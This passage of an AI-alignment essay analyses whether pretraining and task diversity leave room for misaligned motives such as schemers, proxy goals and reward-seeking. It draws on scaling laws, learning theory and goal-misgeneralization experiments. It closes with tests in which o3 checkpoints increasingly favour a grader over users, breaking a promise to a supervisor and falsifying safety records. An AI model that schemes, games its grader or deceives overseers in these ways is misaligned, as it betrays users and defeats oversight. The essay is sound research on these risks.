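Over ten trillion tokens, a gap of one millionth of a nat per token adds up to ten million nats of evidence. That changes the odds by a factor with more than four million digits, which would overwhelm any reasonable prior. The formula is the same as the one for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, except that *n* replaces 1/β, so a β of 0.05 would correspond to a learner that had read only 20 tokens.

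The gap is also detectable despite random variation. Both predictors read the same tokens, so a difficult passage raises both losses, and its effect largely cancels out when they are compared. Suppose their losses on a single token still typically differed by one nat, sometimes in A's favor and sometimes in B's. If these differences were independent, they would add up to about 3 million nats of noise over ten trillion tokens, compared with 10 million nats of evidence. The gap would reach two standard errors after 4 trillion tokens.

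So an ideal learner would detect a motive that distorted its predictions only slightly and rarely. If a motive led a model to give a 51% chance to a word whose true chance is 50%, on one token in 1,000, it would raise the expected loss by about 0.0002 nats on each of those tokens, or 0.0000002 nats per token across all tokens. Ten trillion tokens would still supply about 2 million nats of evidence against it.

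### How far real training falls short

Real training changes one network in small steps, rather than keeping a list of predictors and updating the odds on each. It can reach a better predictor only if small improvements lead there, and it stops well before it runs out of improvements.

We can estimate how far it stops from the best possible loss with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it reads. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, along with a model called Chinchilla that has 70 billion parameters (weights) and read 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula is

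loss = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results of training runs. (This β has nothing to do with the drift penalty.) *E* is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the software behind the original fit had stopped too early, and refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from a published graph. With their constants, Chinchilla finished about 0.16 nats per token above its floor, roughly half because of its limited size and half because of its limited data. This shortfall is more than 150,000 times the gap of a millionth of a nat that would be decisive for the ideal learner.

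A network of limited size can't store every pattern in its training text. A change that improves its predictions about chemistry may make its predictions about cricket slightly worse, so training results in a compromise between the two.

Repeated runs also end at different losses. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained a model with 50 million parameters five times on 6 billion tokens, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The final losses had a standard deviation of about 0.0027 nats. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 for a model with 300 million parameters trained on only 200 million tokens. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained three times, each time on a different sample of a billion tokens, and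 the standard deviation ranged from 0.0002 to 0.003 depending on the batch size.

These differences are tiny by most practical standards. *PolyPythias* (2025), which compares ten runs at each of five model sizes, concludes that language-model training is largely stable, with some exceptions. But even the smallest of these standard deviations is 200 times as large as a millionth of a nat.

### The price of a distracting motive

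A motive could also raise a predictor's loss without distorting any particular prediction, simply by taking up room. Suppose it occupies 1% of a 70-billion-parameter model, which leaves 69.3 billion parameters for predicting text. Only the size term of the scaling law changes, and with the constants from the original fit the cost is

406.4 / (69.3 billion)^0.3392 − 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.3392 ≈ 0.0003 nats per token

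The later fit, with constants of 482.01 and 0.3478, gives almost the same answer, as both come to 0.00029 before rounding. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both fits use results from the same training runs. They also differ mainly in the floor and the value of more data, which don't affect this calculation.

Ajroldi and colleagues' constants for the same formula, which come from separate training runs, give a loss gap of about 0.0005 nats. A newer formula, which lets the benefit of a larger model depend on how much data it gets, gives about 0.0004. These figures are long extrapolations, because the fits used models with at most about a billion parameters. Such extrapolation can be risky. On four published sets of results, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found formulas that fitted at least as well as the standard method's but gave estimates of the computing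 power needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. The estimate of 0.0003 nats is best read as an order of magnitude.

Training Chinchilla on 1% less text would have raised its loss by about the same amount. That increase is a ninth of the standard deviation that Ajroldi and colleagues measured between runs of their small model. Loss may vary less between runs of larger models, but a developer comparing the final losses of two runs would have little chance of noticing that one model contained such a motive.

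At each step, training compares slightly different versions of one network on the same text, so variation between finished runs doesn't obscure the loss the motive adds. Over ten trillion tokens, 0.0003 nats per token amounts to 3 billion nats of evidence. Training can act on that evidence only if small steps that each lower the loss can convert the parameters the motive occupies to a better use. If the motive never affects a prediction, the loss doesn't push directly against it, but weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight a little at each step, might still gradually remove it.

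The figure of 1% is also arbitrary. A motive might need far fewer parameters if it could use knowledge the model already has for predicting text. At the same rate of loss per parameter, an increase of one millionth of a nat corresponds to about 2.4 million parameters out of 70 billion.

Carlsmith's guess therefore seems right about motives that regularly distort predictions, because pretraining provides a great deal of evidence against them. It is much less secure for a motive that only uses a little of the model's capacity. The slack for such a motive depends on what gradient descent can find, which the amount of evidence in the text doesn't determine.

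### When a simpler solution wins

Even an ideal Bayesian learner doesn't always prefer the solution with the lowest loss. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how such a learner trades off loss against complexity.

The theory measures a solution's complexity by how precisely its weights have to be set. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) defines this measure using the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the best. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is called the learning coefficient. Making ε 100 times smaller leaves a tenth of the volume if λ is 1/2, but only one ten-billionth if λ is 5. A solution with a small λ is simple in the sense that it still works after many changes to its weights.

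For a standard statistical model with *d* parameters and a single best setting, λ is *d*/2. A neural network's λ can be much lower because many settings compute the same function. For instance, if a component's output doesn't affect the network's output, the weights inside that component can take any value.

The learner's preference for a region of weight settings depends on a quantity called free energy. For *n* data points and a solution with loss *L*, it is approximately

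*nL* + λ ln *n*

and the learner prefers the region where it is lowest. Compare a complex solution with a simpler one whose loss is higher by Δ*L* and whose learning coefficient is lower by Δλ. The simpler but worse solution wins as long as

*n*Δ*L* < Δλ × ln *n*

If Δλ is 1,000, the limits are:

| Data points (*n*) | Largest loss gap at which the simpler solution wins |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.014 nats |
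| 1 billion | 0.00002 nats |
| 10 trillion | 0.000000003 nats |

The limit falls quickly as *n* grows because the evidence against the worse solution grows in proportion to *n*, while the advantage of simplicity grows only with the logarithm of *n*. A solution that is worse by 0.0003 nats per token would need a learning coefficient about 100 million lower to remain favored after ten trillion tokens.

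In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply the trade-off to alignment. They consider a simple, misaligned solution and a more complex one that does what the developers intended and has a lower loss. If ordinary training behaves like a Bayesian learner that receives more and more data, it could favor the misaligned solution for part of the run, despite its higher loss. By the formula, more data would eventually reverse this, provided training could still move from the misaligned solution to the intended one.

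Under a drift penalty, two motives with the same reward keep their starting odds. When two solutions have the same loss, however, the Bayesian learner favors the one with the lower learning coefficient, as *Patterning* (2026) explains. Its advantage is Δλ × ln *n*, which keeps growing with more data. With Δλ at 1,000 and a billion data points, the advantage is about 20,700 nats. If the learning coefficients are also equal, the choice depends on smaller terms that the formula leaves out, according to *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025). *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives a similar formula with lost reward in place of loss, so the trade-off also applies outside prediction.

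All of this describes a Bayesian learner, and it is unclear how well it describes gradient descent. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) states that there is little reason in advance to expect ordinary training methods to prefer solutions that are simple in this sense. But *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) cites experiments in which the theory's tools have helped researchers understand networks trained in the usual way. Levine calls the connection between Bayesian learning and gradient descent a central open question. Until someone answers it, 0.00002 nats is a limit for an idealized learner with an assumed Δλ, and we can't use it to predict what a particular training run will do.

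### Why the lowest loss needs no aim at loss

Different solutions can have different losses, but it doesn't follow that a loss-seeker has a lower loss than every other predictor. In pretraining, the text is fixed before the model sees it. For any given context, the model's average loss is

average loss = entropy of the next token + KL divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones

The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is, and it is the same for every model. The KL divergence is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. Any network that returns the correct probabilities for each context in the training text therefore has the lowest possible loss, whatever happens inside it. A loss-seeker would reason that these probabilities minimize its expected loss and would output them too, so its loss would be no lower than that of any other network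 that outputs them.

Reinforcement learning also has a best input-output function, but the scoring rule may change from task to task, so a model that aims at reward has a reason to work out which rule applies. Pretraining covers a vast range of situations but uses only one scoring rule, so the first step of the argument from variety, that varied tasks reward different things, barely applies to it.

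Fixed text also removes a reason to plan ahead, because the model's prediction of one token doesn't affect which token comes next in the training data. Training does encourage the network to do calculations at one token that help it with later ones, since this lowers the total loss. But the model can't make later text easier to predict by changing its current prediction, so giving up accuracy for that purpose raises the loss now without lowering it later.

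Experiments show that small networks can compute the same function through different internal mechanisms. Levine describes networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group, a mathematical structure in which any two elements combine to give a third. The networks build their answers from different mathematical components depending on the random seed. Testing on more data of the same kind can't reveal which mechanism a network uses if both give the right answers there.

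The essay *Using predictors in corrigible systems* argues that an ideal predictor has no room for goals beyond its current prediction, because acting on such a goal would bias some of its outputs. It separates the model's goals from those of characters in the text. To continue a letter from a con artist, a model has to represent what the con artist wants, but it doesn't have to want the same thing.

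That distinction is useful, but the argument for the stronger claim depends on the essay's assumption that an "ideal" predictor is unbiased on every input. This assumption rules out a schemer that predicts training text perfectly and waits for a later opportunity. A low training loss doesn't rule out such a model, because it has no bias that training could detect.

### What a predictor might be

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists nine kinds of very capable language model that pretraining might produce. For each, we can ask whether it could reach the lowest loss on fixed text if all nine knew the same facts and thinking about goals used no resources.

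| What the model might be | Could it reach the lowest loss? |
|---|---|
| A model of the world, including how the world produces the training text | Yes |
| A general inductor, which considers every process that might be producing the text | Yes |
| An agent that minimizes its loss | Yes |
| An agent that maximizes its accuracy over the long run | Yes, if it recognizes that it can't influence the text |
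| A schemer | Yes, while it expects good predictions to help it gain power |
| A loose collection of heuristics | Only if they cover everything in the text |
| A model of which tokens tend to follow which | No, if prediction requires understanding the world |
| A simulator that picks from a repertoire of people | No, if the text also depends on those people's surroundings |
| An agent with a stand-in goal, such as grammatical sentences | No, wherever the goal and accurate prediction differ |

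The first five tie, and only two of them are agents that aim at predictive success for its own sake. Hubinger and colleagues set the last four aside for models that can do other intellectual work at a human level. They argue that predicting people takes more than loose heuristics, and that what people write depends too much on their surroundings for a model to simulate one author in isolation. They expect further training to remove proxy goals, because these should eventually lead to worse predictions.

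That last expectation depends on how large a loss gap can persist through training. An agent that cared only about grammar would predict ungrammatical forum posts badly, so the gap would be large and training would very likely close it. A stand-in goal that raised the loss by a millionth of a nat would be much harder to rule out. The case against heuristics has a similar weakness. Real models fall well short of the lowest possible loss, so a large enough collection of heuristics might predict as well as they do.

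A schemer is the only one of the five whose final goal is unrelated to prediction. Hubinger and colleagues reason that any non-scheming agent with such a goal would predict less well while pursuing it, which would leave a loss gap for training to act on.

Hubinger and colleagues use simplicity to judge which of the tied possibilities is most likely. Hubinger had already argued in *Sticky goals* that a complex training objective favors schemers. Next-token prediction is much simpler to specify than human preferences, at least for a model that already understands the world, so schemers should have less of an advantage here. But a predictor also needs a rule for what counts as its data in new situations, such as when no one is collecting text any more, whereas a schemer can work out which predictions would bring it the most power. Hubinger and colleagues think pretraining is less likely than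 other kinds of training to produce schemers, but they don't consider the matter settled. They measure simplicity by description length, which isn't the same as the learning coefficient λ.

### Where aiming at loss could still help

The ties depend on every model knowing the same things. A loss-seeker might have a reason to learn something other predictors overlook, such as how developers chose the training text. Hubinger and colleagues list this as one way that understanding its own situation could help a model predict, along with predicting machine learning papers, the actions of AI companies, and text the model itself wrote.

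Suppose that 10% of web pages with a certain kind of opening are spam, and that the developers' filter removes 90% of the spam. In the training text, only 1 page in 91 with that opening is spam, or about 1.1%. A model that predicted the web as a whole would assign spam a probability of 10%, which would raise its average loss by about 0.07 nats at the point where it becomes clear whether the page is spam.

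A model doesn't need to aim at minimizing loss to avoid this extra loss. If such pages are common, it will learn the 1.1% figure from how often they turn out to be spam. If they are rare, it will have to reason about the filter, but a model that represents how the world produces its training text can treat the filter as another fact about the world. A loss-seeker has an advantage only if its goal leads it to apply this knowledge in cases where the other model hasn't learned to.

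Aiming at loss also takes up parameters that the model could otherwise use for prediction. If it took up 1% of a 70-billion-parameter model, it would have to reduce loss by 0.07 nats on more than about four tokens in every 1,000 to make up for those parameters.

A more general advantage could come from managing the model's limited resources. No network can simulate the whole world before predicting each word, so it has to choose what to work out in detail. Hubinger and colleagues note that an agent might make this choice better than a plain predictor. They think any competent predictor probably needs some internal planning to do so, such as deciding whether to focus on an author's argument or on details like formatting and choice of synonyms. That planning needs some standard for which calculations are worth doing, and expected loss would be a natural one. But a network could also learn which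 calculations tend to help in which contexts without representing its loss.

These possibilities could make a loss-seeker slightly better than its rivals in a network of limited size, but they don't show how large the gap would be. This also changes if a model's predictions influence what they predict, because the text is then no longer fixed. Hubinger and colleagues have a related worry, that a predictor might begin to treat the outside world as another resource for making predictions. During pretraining on fixed text, such a model would get the same loss as one that planned only its own calculations.

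## Whether more kinds of task reduce the slack

When training favors two motives equally, adding a new kind of task can change that only if the motives lead to different behavior on the task. Even then, the task may be too rare for the difference to affect the result of training.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting coins. In the game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level full of enemies and obstacles and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. The 100,000 software-generated training levels had different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" both led to the reward in every level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the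 level.

They then trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in anywhere from 0 to 20% of the training levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at going for the coin, and higher shares helped further. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) had included an early graph of these results. One reader judged from the graph that random placement in 2% of levels cut the failures to about a third, and also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often once some coins were random.

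The performance gap behind this change was small, because running right collects many coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that had trained only with coins at the right-hand end still got 59% of randomly placed ones. A crude program that always moved or jumped to the right got about 55.5%. Such an agent therefore loses roughly 0.41 coins on each random level, and if 2% of levels are random, its gap is

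0.02 × 0.41 ≈ 0.008 coins per level

That is close to the 0.006 gap in the faulty-grader example, yet it was enough to prevent most of the failures. One likely reason is that all of the loss falls on levels where the agent can see that the coin is in an unusual place.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level even though it had trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth, at any position there. Agents in a maze game needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues put cheese in the top right corner of each maze, then trained other agents with the cheese in larger and larger regions around that corner. The agents still relied on the location until the region was quite large.

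Training that distinguishes between two possible motives can also leave others indistinguishable. The original CoinRun agent might have learned to go right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting it pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates at the wall. So the same training had produced two stand-ins for the coin within one system.

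### What perfect behavior reveals

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning observe an agent's behavior and try to work out what reward it is pursuing. Their results are relevant here because ordinary training also responds only to behavior.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why behavior may not identify a reward. Some differences between rewards never affect behavior. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for reaching four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because only the units and the zero point have changed. Other differences affect behavior only in environments the observer hasn't seen. The tie in CoinRun is of this second kind, so it can be broken by adding environments where the tied rewards lead to different behavior.

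Amin and Singh imagine an experimenter who can build any environment out of a fixed list of states and watch the agent act perfectly in each one. The experimenter can then work out the agent's reward in two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
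2. In each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. Adjust the odds from one environment to the next until the agent is nearly indifferent. Those odds show how much it values the state.

With 1,000 states, this takes about 10 environments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to measure all the others to within 1% of the range. So about 27 well-chosen environments can determine a goal almost completely, apart from its units.

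This seems to support the claim that enough variety rules out every motive but one, but no experiment can rule out an agent that gets the same reward everywhere. Such an agent is indifferent to what it does, so it might act exactly as an agent with some other goal would. The nearest equivalent in training is a network that gives the right outputs from habit and has no goal.

The method also measures only the states on the list. If gold coins are the only gold objects on it, the method can't distinguish a desire for coins from a desire for gold things. It also assumes that the agent pursues its own reward in each environment. A schemer would pursue the training reward instead, so the experimenter would identify that reward and miss the schemer's real goal.

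Which environments are used matters as well as how many. Amin and Singh simulated an agent on a 10-by-10 grid, where the experimenter could change only the walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts to infer these values misjudged some square by more than 5. After 25 mazes that an algorithm picked for how much they would reveal, the largest error averaged 0.27. After 25 random mazes it was still 0.97 at best, and further random mazes seemed to have stopped helping. CoinRun's 100,000 layouts had a similar weakness, since they were varied but all left the same question open.

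*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes exactly which rewards can't be told apart by watching perfect behavior in one environment. Suppose an action leads to outcome X half the time and to outcome Y the other half. A reward of 1 for X and 0 for Y has the same average as a reward of 0 for X and 1 for Y, so the agent's choices can't show which it is pursuing. In a new environment where the action always leads to X, the action earns 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second.

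They prove that even a small change in the environment can matter this much. If the chance of X rises from 50% to 51%, some reward that fitted the old behavior perfectly gives the action an average value of −10 instead of 0.5. But that reward has to be extreme, about −525 for X and +525 for Y. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the same change can separate two such rewards by only 0.02. The theorem also requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome, whereas Amin and Singh attach rewards to states. Skalse and colleagues suggest that watching an agent in several environments would reduce the ambiguity.

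### What near-perfect behavior leaves open

Real training rarely produces perfect behavior, so more goals remain possible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) defines the set of possible rewards as those under which the observed behavior falls short of the best possible by at most ε, so the set grows with ε. With several demonstrators, a reward has to fit all of them, which narrows the set. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, found that observing several imperfect experts alongside a perfect one can narrow the set a lot.

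*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can accept an agent with the wrong goal if too few levels are "distinguishing", meaning that an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still lose reward. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training accepts any agent within ε of the best average score. If distinguishing levels make up no more than a share ε of training, an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly on every level can pass, because it loses at most 1 point on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, for an average loss of at most ε.

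Here ε is the slack, and the theorem shows only that the wrong goal can survive. To test whether it does, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in several maze games. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and under ordinary training the mouse learned to go to the corner unless about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and separating the two in 1% of levels was enough to teach the mouse to seek the cheese. Training for much longer lowered that threshold slightly. When 1% of levels had the cheese away from the corner, the corner-seeking mouse could lose at most 0.01 points per level on average, and training didn't correct it. In CoinRun, a gap of about 0.008 made a large difference. So the share of tasks that must distinguish the right goal from the wrong one varies even between simple games.

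More variety can also make a particular gap smaller. Suppose a motive loses 0.3 points on one kind of task and nothing on any other, and all kinds are equally common. With 10 kinds of task, the average gap is 0.03. With 1,000 kinds it is 0.0003, because the kind on which the motive fails makes up a smaller share of training. Adding tasks widens the average gap only if the motive loses more on the new ones than it already loses on average. However, the motive still loses 0.3 points on that one kind of task, so a model that can recognize tasks of that kind may learn to treat them as an exception.

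Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training more often on levels with high regret, where the agent's score falls furthest below the best possible. An algorithm finds these levels and repeats them, so rare distinguishing levels become common as long as the agent keeps failing on them. In the corner maze, the mouse learned to find the cheese under every version of this method when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing. The strongest version worked in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000.

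That version had access to the true best score for each level. One version that had only an estimate of that score did worse than ordinary training in a game about keys and chests. And if training contains no distinguishing levels, the algorithm has none to repeat unless it can create them.

### How much variety a toy model needs

These experiments compare one narrow goal with another, or with the goal that the game rewards. They don't show when a model starts to reason about reward itself. *Physics of RL* addresses this with a mathematical model, in which every attempt at a task either involves reward-seeking reasoning or doesn't. In each environment,

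average reward = *p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *L*

Here *p* is the share of attempts that are reward-seeking, *S* is the average reward on those attempts, and *L* is the average reward on the rest. The essay calls *S* the reward-seeking skill and *L* the local skill. Training can raise both skills to the maximum, so reward-seeking is never necessary.

From the essay's assumptions, we can reconstruct how the three quantities change, if training is plain gradient ascent on their log-odds. (The essay's own equations may differ in detail.)

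change in log-odds of *p* ∝ *p*(1 − *p*) × (*S* − *L*)

change in log-odds of *S* ∝ *p* × *S*(1 − *S*)

change in log-odds of *L* ∝ (1 − *p*) × *L*(1 − *L*)

Reward-seeking and the local skill each have their own learning speed, or "learnability". Reward-seeking becomes more common only while it works better than the local skill, and each improves only on the attempts that use it. If reward-seeking starts out rare, the local skill gets almost all the practice and may catch up before reward-seeking has spread. Reward-seeking therefore prevails in a single environment only if it has an initial advantage or improves much faster.

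Variety affects training through transfer from one environment to others. With *N* identical environments and transfer *c* between any two, an update becomes 1 + (*N* − 1) × *c* times as large. If reward-seeking transfers well and local skills don't, adding environments makes reward-seeking spread faster without speeding up the local skills. The essay defines "critical diversity" as the smallest number of environments at which the trained model's average share of reward-seeking passes a set threshold.

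We can estimate this number from the equations. Suppose that reward-seeking transfers perfectly, local skills don't transfer at all, and the learning speeds are equal. While *p* is small, 1/*p* falls at a rate of *N* × (*S* − *L*). For reward-seeking to take over, 1/*p* has to fall almost all the way before *L* catches up with *S*, which gives

critical diversity ≈ 1 / (starting value of *p* × *G*)

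where *G* is the skill advantage added up over the time it lasts. If *S* stays at 0.5 and *L* starts at 0.2, *G* is about 1.1. A model that starts with reward-seeking in one attempt in 1,000 then needs roughly 900 environments before reward-seeking wins. One that starts at one in 10,000 needs roughly 9,000.

This relation is a straight line on a log-log graph, and the essay reports a nearly straight line from its own calculations. The shape depends on the update rule. Natural policy gradient doesn't slow down when a motive is rare, so under that rule the critical diversity would grow only with the logarithm of 1/*p*, and the line would bend.

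The essay also reports simulations with unequal environments. Each environment had a position in an abstract space, and learning transferred more between closer environments. Learning speeds and starting skills varied at random. The simulations used up to 10,000 environments in three arrangements, two four-dimensional and one 100-dimensional. Critical diversity again rose as the prior fell, with similar slopes in all three arrangements. The numbers of environments mean little, because the distances in each arrangement were rescaled to make the results comparable.

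### What drives the toy model's result

In these simulations, more variety led to more reward-seeking only when reward-seeking gave the model a higher score at the start, on average, and transferred to other environments at least as well as local skills did. Neither condition is certain to hold. For example, a model that reasons about its grader might guess wrong or waste effort, and would then score lower at the start.

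Transfer matters even more in the simplified calculation. If local skills also transfer, even at 1% strength, adding environments can speed up reward-seeking relative to the local skill by at most a factor of 100. The example with a prior of one in 1,000 needs a factor of about 900, so no number of environments would be enough. At 0.1% strength, reward-seeking could still win, but it would take about 8,000 environments instead of 900. The essay's simulations are more favorable to reward-seeking, possibly because their environments differ, so reward-seeking that happens to start out common in one can spread to the others.

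One commenter on the essay wondered whether generality separates reward-seeking from local skills, and decided that it doesn't, because arithmetic probably generalizes well too. Careful reading and checking one's work probably do too. A model that learned such skills could do well in new environments without thinking about reward. But the skills would also help a reward-seeking model, so they wouldn't necessarily close the gap between the two models. The essay mentions a variant in which reward-seeking attempts benefit from local skills but local skills don't benefit from reward-seeking attempts, and says that reward-seeking would win more easily there.

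The same commenter thought the model should account for the effort of learning and using each skill. As with the grader that is wrong on 2% of tasks, even a small disadvantage can cancel the benefit of reward-seeking. The model also treats every attempt as either fully reward-seeking or not reward-seeking at all, and it trains on all the environments at once. The essay describes several of the model's assumptions as unrealistic.

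The essay proposes to test the model on language models built for the purpose, since it would be hopelessly difficult to check each assumption in an existing training run. Researchers would first:

- choose or create environments in which reasoning about reward helps the model
- fine-tune the model to reason this way often enough for a small experiment to pick it up

They would then train on each environment separately and check whether larger advantages make reward-seeking spread faster. They would test in the other environments to measure how well the reasoning and the skills transfer. They would also train on groups of environments of different sizes. If the toy model is right, reward-seeking should take over from a lower starting level when the group is larger.

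### Many tasks, few scoring rules

This leaves open what counts as a separate environment. If developers use only a handful of scoring rules, as *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests they may, a model could score well with one narrow motive for each rule, however many tasks there are.

| Training | Situations | Scoring rules | A way to earn full reward without aiming at reward |
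|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun with the coin at the end | 100,000 levels | 1 | Go right |
| Programming problems with automatic tests | 10,000 problems | 1 | Pass the tests |
| The same problems, plus essays that one reward model grades | 20,000 tasks | 2 | Pass the tests in programming, and write what that reward model likes in essays |
| Games that each reward something different | 1,000 games | 1,000 | Work out the aim of each game and pursue it |

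In the programming example, the motive of passing tests transfers from one problem to the next as easily as reward-seeking does, so in the toy model 10,000 such problems give reward-seeking no more advantage than one would. If training has 10,000 tasks but only five scoring rules, and a motive learned under one rule doesn't help under another, variety gives reward-seeking an advantage of about 5, not 10,000. A motive that starts at one attempt in 1,000 would need an advantage of about 900.

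The number of rules matters less than whether the model being trained can find something simpler that they have in common. Suppose a grader model marks every answer against a list of requirements written for that task. Each list is a different rule, but "meet the listed requirements" could be enough for all of them if the model being trained can see the lists or guess what they contain. If it can't, it has to work out what the grader will reward on each task, which is much closer to reward-seeking.

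A motive such as passing tests can lead to different behavior than reward-seeking, though the two may look alike because the tests are part of the grading process. If developers announced that failing the tests on a certain problem would earn more reward, a model that seeks reward would fail them, while one that wants to pass tests wouldn't. Ordinary training doesn't include such problems, so it doesn't distinguish between the two motives.

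The handful-of-rules argument shows that narrow motives can be enough, but it doesn't show that training will produce them. General motives still have an advantage, since training reinforces them in more places. That advantage is smaller if a new environment uses a familiar scoring rule, because an existing motive may already fit.

### When the grader is right

If graders reward exactly what developers want, adding more tasks or scoring rules would not separate a reward-seeker from an equally capable model that wants what its developers intend. The two get the same score on every task, so the performance gap stays at zero however many tasks are added. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' terms, there are no distinguishing levels.

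Moving the coin worked because the two goals then led to different places, and the reward favored one of them. Rearranging accurately graded tasks can't separate a reward-seeker from an aligned model in this way, because both want to do whatever a new task rewards. The reward-seeker wants to do it for the reward, and the aligned model wants to do it because the developers want it done.

If the graders sometimes make mistakes that the reward-seeker can predict, variety can break this tie in the reward-seeker's favor, because new kinds of task may bring new mistakes. Suppose each new kind has a 1% chance of containing a mistake worth exploiting, independently of the others. With 100 kinds, the chance that none contains such a mistake is about 37%, and with 500 it is less than 1%.

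Training on high-regret tasks could make this worse. An honest model has no regret on accurately graded tasks, but it does have regret where a mistaken grader gives more reward for a dishonest answer. An algorithm that searches for regret would find those tasks and repeat them. If it raised their share from 2% to 50%, the honest model's performance gap in the earlier example would grow from 0.006 to 0.15. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases.

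## What tests on trained models show

A model that learns its grader disagrees with its users has a reason to side with the grader if it seeks reward, but not if it is motivated to serve its users. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this difference to test several models, including early versions of OpenAI's o3.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues taught the model about each grader preference by fine-tuning it on about 4,600 made-up documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that treat the preference as an established fact. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it, so the model can't learn the behavior by imitation. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been easier, but the preferences were invented and often implausible, so a model might not have believed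 them. A capable model might also have recognized the prompt as a test and done whatever it thought the testers wanted.

Early trials revealed another problem. A model that learned what one party wanted tended to assume that other parties wanted it too. If a model hears that the grader likes a certain coding style and then adopts it, it may be trying to please its users, who it assumes have the same taste. To rule this out, each model learns two opposing preferences. One copy learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is then

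grader gap = rate of comprehensions when only the grader prefers them − rate when only users prefer them

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues convert the rates to log-odds before averaging over tasks, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified which party each version was trained to please, and the grader-pleasing version favored the grader over users by a gap of 81 percentage points. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version still leaned slightly toward the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the training to please users was the least effective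 of the three. How much the gap changes from one version of a model to another is therefore more informative than its size in a single version.

### Grader-following during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a part of o3's reinforcement learning that targeted capabilities, before any safety training. They set four parties against each other in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European Union law about coding style. With three style choices, six pairs and two directions, they needed 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. They measured each model's coding style on 14 sets of tasks.

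On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints in all three comparisons with other parties. Allowing for sampling noise, the estimated probability of an increase rounded to 100% in each. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so o3 wasn't simply becoming more responsive to anything it read in the documents.

The results varied across sets of tasks. The increase was clear on the short Python tasks. On tasks that combined programming with an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank, with a 17% chance that it had grown. On a set of standard programming exercises, the chance of growth was between 60% and 81%, depending on which party the grader was compared with.

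Coding style is a harmless choice, so they also tested honesty. In one task, the model can finish a program only by using a certain editing tool, but to get the necessary access it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
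|---|---|---|---|
| **Early checkpoint** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late checkpoint** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the grader's supposed preference multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and about 68 in the late one. In a second test, where the model could falsify an airline's safety records, the effect was again small early in training and large later.

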